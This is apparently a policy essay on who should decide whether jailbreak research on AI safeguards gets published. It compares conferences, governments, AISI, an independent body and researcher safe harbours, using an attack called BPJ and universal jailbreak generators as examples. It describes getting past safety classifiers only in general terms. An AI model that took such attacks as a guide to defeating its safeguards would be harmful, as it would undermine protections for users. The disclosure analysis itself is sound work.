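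Rules on sharing code discourage authors from withholding it. USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy* allowed even an accepted paper to be rejected if its authors failed to share their code and data. The USENIX rules for 2026 allowed exceptions for ethical concerns, such as exploits for unknown software flaws. secartifacts' *Submission instructions*, another guide for security authors, lets reviewers decide whether the reason for withholding is good enough. If it isn't, the authors must share the material or the paper will not be published.

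Under its 2027 rules, USENIX now lists "adversarial risk" among the acceptable reasons for keeping material private, and asks authors to let reviewers see it in confidence if they can. This would suit an attack like BPJ, because independent experts could check the code without its becoming public, although any of them could leak it. USENIX no longer requires every paper to discuss ethics, but it strongly encourages authors to do so, and reviewers can ask for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors must still explain why they are withholding code, but have to explain a decision to release it only if asked.

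Other conferences have different rules. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy only "strongly encouraged" authors to share their code for 2027. In 2026, CCS, another large security conference, followed USENIX's 2026 guidance and expected authors to reason about the ethics of their work, including responsible disclosure. Authors who disagree with one committee can therefore try another. *PLOS ONE* accepted the horsepox paper after two journals had rejected it. If three journals each independently reject a dangerous paper 80% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one accepts it.

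Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies, universities and civil society groups, anticipated this conflict when it described a team that loses a conference place because it considers its data too dangerous to publish. Its 2021 white paper made six recommendations to researchers, research leaders, conferences and journals. They include looking at possible harms earlier in a project and giving risky papers a separate review. The organisation also suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by secrecy agreements, who could advise authors and reviewers. These experts would be more useful before submission, when authors can still change what they release, than during peer review.

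### Governments

Governments can forbid publication or require a licence, and their intelligence agencies may know which attackers are close to finding a method. These agencies also use unpublished flaws to spy on other countries. The US National Security Agency exploited a flaw in Windows for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of the attack code. In May 2017, criminals used the leaked code in the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many computers didn't have it.

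Export controls aimed at attackers can easily restrict defenders too. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and related technology, agreed to control tools and knowledge for making "intrusion software". The main target was spyware sold to repressive governments. When US officials proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to send details of a bug to a vendor abroad. They would not have needed one to publish the same details, because the controls exempt public information. In December 2017 the countries also exempted technical information that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. A jailbreak generator may not count as intrusion software, since the definition concerns programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change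 how software runs. But any new control on attack algorithms would need a similar exemption from the start.

China has given the state a larger role. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists unless they have consulted the vendor and officials have assessed the case. They also may not publish tools made for harmful exploitation, or share unpublished flaws with anyone abroad except the product's maker. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported the Log4Shell flaw to the group that maintained the affected software, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

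These rules prevent a careless release, but they also give one government knowledge of many unfixed flaws. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's reports reached bodies connected to China's main intelligence service. If the rules apply to jailbreaks, which is unclear, a Chinese researcher could warn a foreign AI developer but not a foreign clearinghouse.

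The United States chose a voluntary system for software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told officials to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks. If a researcher uses a jailbroken model to find a bug in a bank's software, the clearinghouse has a clear role in fixing the bug but no stated role in fixing the model's safeguards. The Treasury had to consult the NSA's director, among other officials, when setting up the clearinghouse, so researchers may worry, as they do about China, that the state will use what they report.

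The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it was already receiving reports. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would run it from day to day or how they would protect sensitive data. By September, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War were managing it. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle discloses flaws through an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon, where CERT/CC is based, and does not replace ordinary disclosure programmes. Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that experts thought the government had oversold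 Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Responsibility within the government also keeps shifting. The June order barred using its section on advanced models to require a licence for releasing them, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5. In October President Trump announced another task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, apparently without CISA (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). An author who wanted an official decision on an attack algorithm would have trouble knowing which office could make it.

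AISI represents a different kind of government involvement. It attacks safeguards, advises the companies that build them and publishes some of what it finds. Companies that already work with AISI are more likely to act on its warnings, as they did with BPJ. AISI doesn't sell a competing model, so it has less to gain from embarrassing a developer than another developer would.

The same closeness to developers could make AISI hesitate to publish. AISI depends on them for the special access its tests require, and a company that disliked a report might offer less next time. As part of a government, AISI may also face pressure to keep a useful attack secret. Nothing in the BPJ case suggests that either happened. Still, AISI invented the attack, chose what to redact and judged whether the redaction worked. An outside reviewer with access to the full paper could have checked that judgement while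 leaving the decision to AISI.

### Independent bodies

An independent body could consider the interests of several developers and the public at once. It would also be an obvious institution to defer to, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend deferring to one as a way to avoid the unilateralist's curse. But it would need funding, and every likely source has a drawback.

Developers can afford to pay, but a company that supplies a third of the budget could threaten to withdraw after a decision it dislikes. A compulsory fee based on each company's size would be safer than voluntary gifts. Government funding can stop suddenly. In April 2025 the contract behind the CVE catalogue of software flaws came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. An endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS lasts longer, but would have to be much larger to pay for staff who handle new attacks every week.

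A review body would be hard to staff without conflicts of interest, because most people who can judge a new attack on AI safeguards work for a developer, used to work for one or hope to. Excluding all of them would leave too few experts. The body could instead publish their financial interests and keep them off cases involving their employers. It would also need biologists and security specialists to judge how dangerous a jailbroken model's answers are, which they can do without seeing the attack.

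Someone must be able to overrule the independent body so that its mistakes can be corrected. Giving that power to a single developer would create the veto that independence was meant to prevent, and letting authors ignore decisions would leave the body with no more power over publication than CERT/CC has. Both sides could instead appeal to a second panel, with a short deadline and published reasons. Those reasons could omit technical details and still let outsiders see whether the body always sided with developers.

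### Legal protection for researchers

A developer can influence what is published before anyone writes a paper, because it can close a researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator copied existing works. Meta and Anthropic offered security researchers legal protection but kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith.

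Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and someone other than the company would make the final decision on whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would let them appeal if it did. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

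A company can promise not to sue researchers, but it cannot protect them from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that is a policy, not a law. A technical safe harbour could also help attackers who claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse that the developer traces to the researchers' access.

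A university group without AISI's exemption from account bans probably could not have finished the search that BPJ required. If outside researchers can't do this work, developers will learn about general attack algorithms mainly from government testers, their own staff or criminals with a supply of accounts.

After seeing a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained somewhat unclear. In October 2024, however, the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the US law against bypassing digital locks. Companies' terms for reporting jailbreaks still differed widely in August 2026, so a researcher's protection depends on which company's model they test. This is a serious obstacle for researchers whose attacks work on several companies' models.

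### One narrow exploit and one broad algorithm

The case for each arrangement depends on the finding. One researcher might find a prompt that gets a single company's model to write an exploit for a well-known bug, something free tools can already do. Another might build a program that generates universal jailbreaks against five companies' classifiers, when none of the companies has a lasting fix.

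| Who decides | The narrow prompt | The broad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Authors alone | They report it and publish within weeks; a mistake does little harm | One optimistic group can release the code for everyone |
| The first developer told | It blocks the prompt, but may keep the finding secret to avoid embarrassment | It protects its own model and has little reason to warn rivals |
| A conference | The case is probably over before reviewers read the paper | Reviewers can check the code privately, unless the authors have already posted it |
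| A government | Officials may overreact, as Anthropic says they did with Fable 5 | Officials can warn all five companies, but might keep the attack for their own use |
| An independent body | It adds delay for little benefit | It can warn all five together and set one embargo, but becomes a target for theft |

Authors can reasonably decide for themselves whether to publish the narrow prompt, after giving the developer a short time to respond. The developer would block it sooner than a committee could meet. The broad algorithm justifies the trouble of an outside decision, because a mistake would affect several companies and nobody could reverse it.

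Someone has to decide whether an attack is narrow or broad. A developer may call it narrow to avoid attention, while a researcher who wants credit may call it universal. A finding can also become broader with further work, as AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 did. An independent body could do a quick initial check and take over only the cases that turn out to be broad.

Authors might still reject the body's decision. It could not stop them from publishing unless the law gave it that power, but developers could make their safe harbours conditional on following its process. Authors who published early would then lose that protection and any reward. For this to be fair, the body would also have to accept a deadline. If it had not given reasons for a longer embargo by then, the authors could publish and keep their protection.
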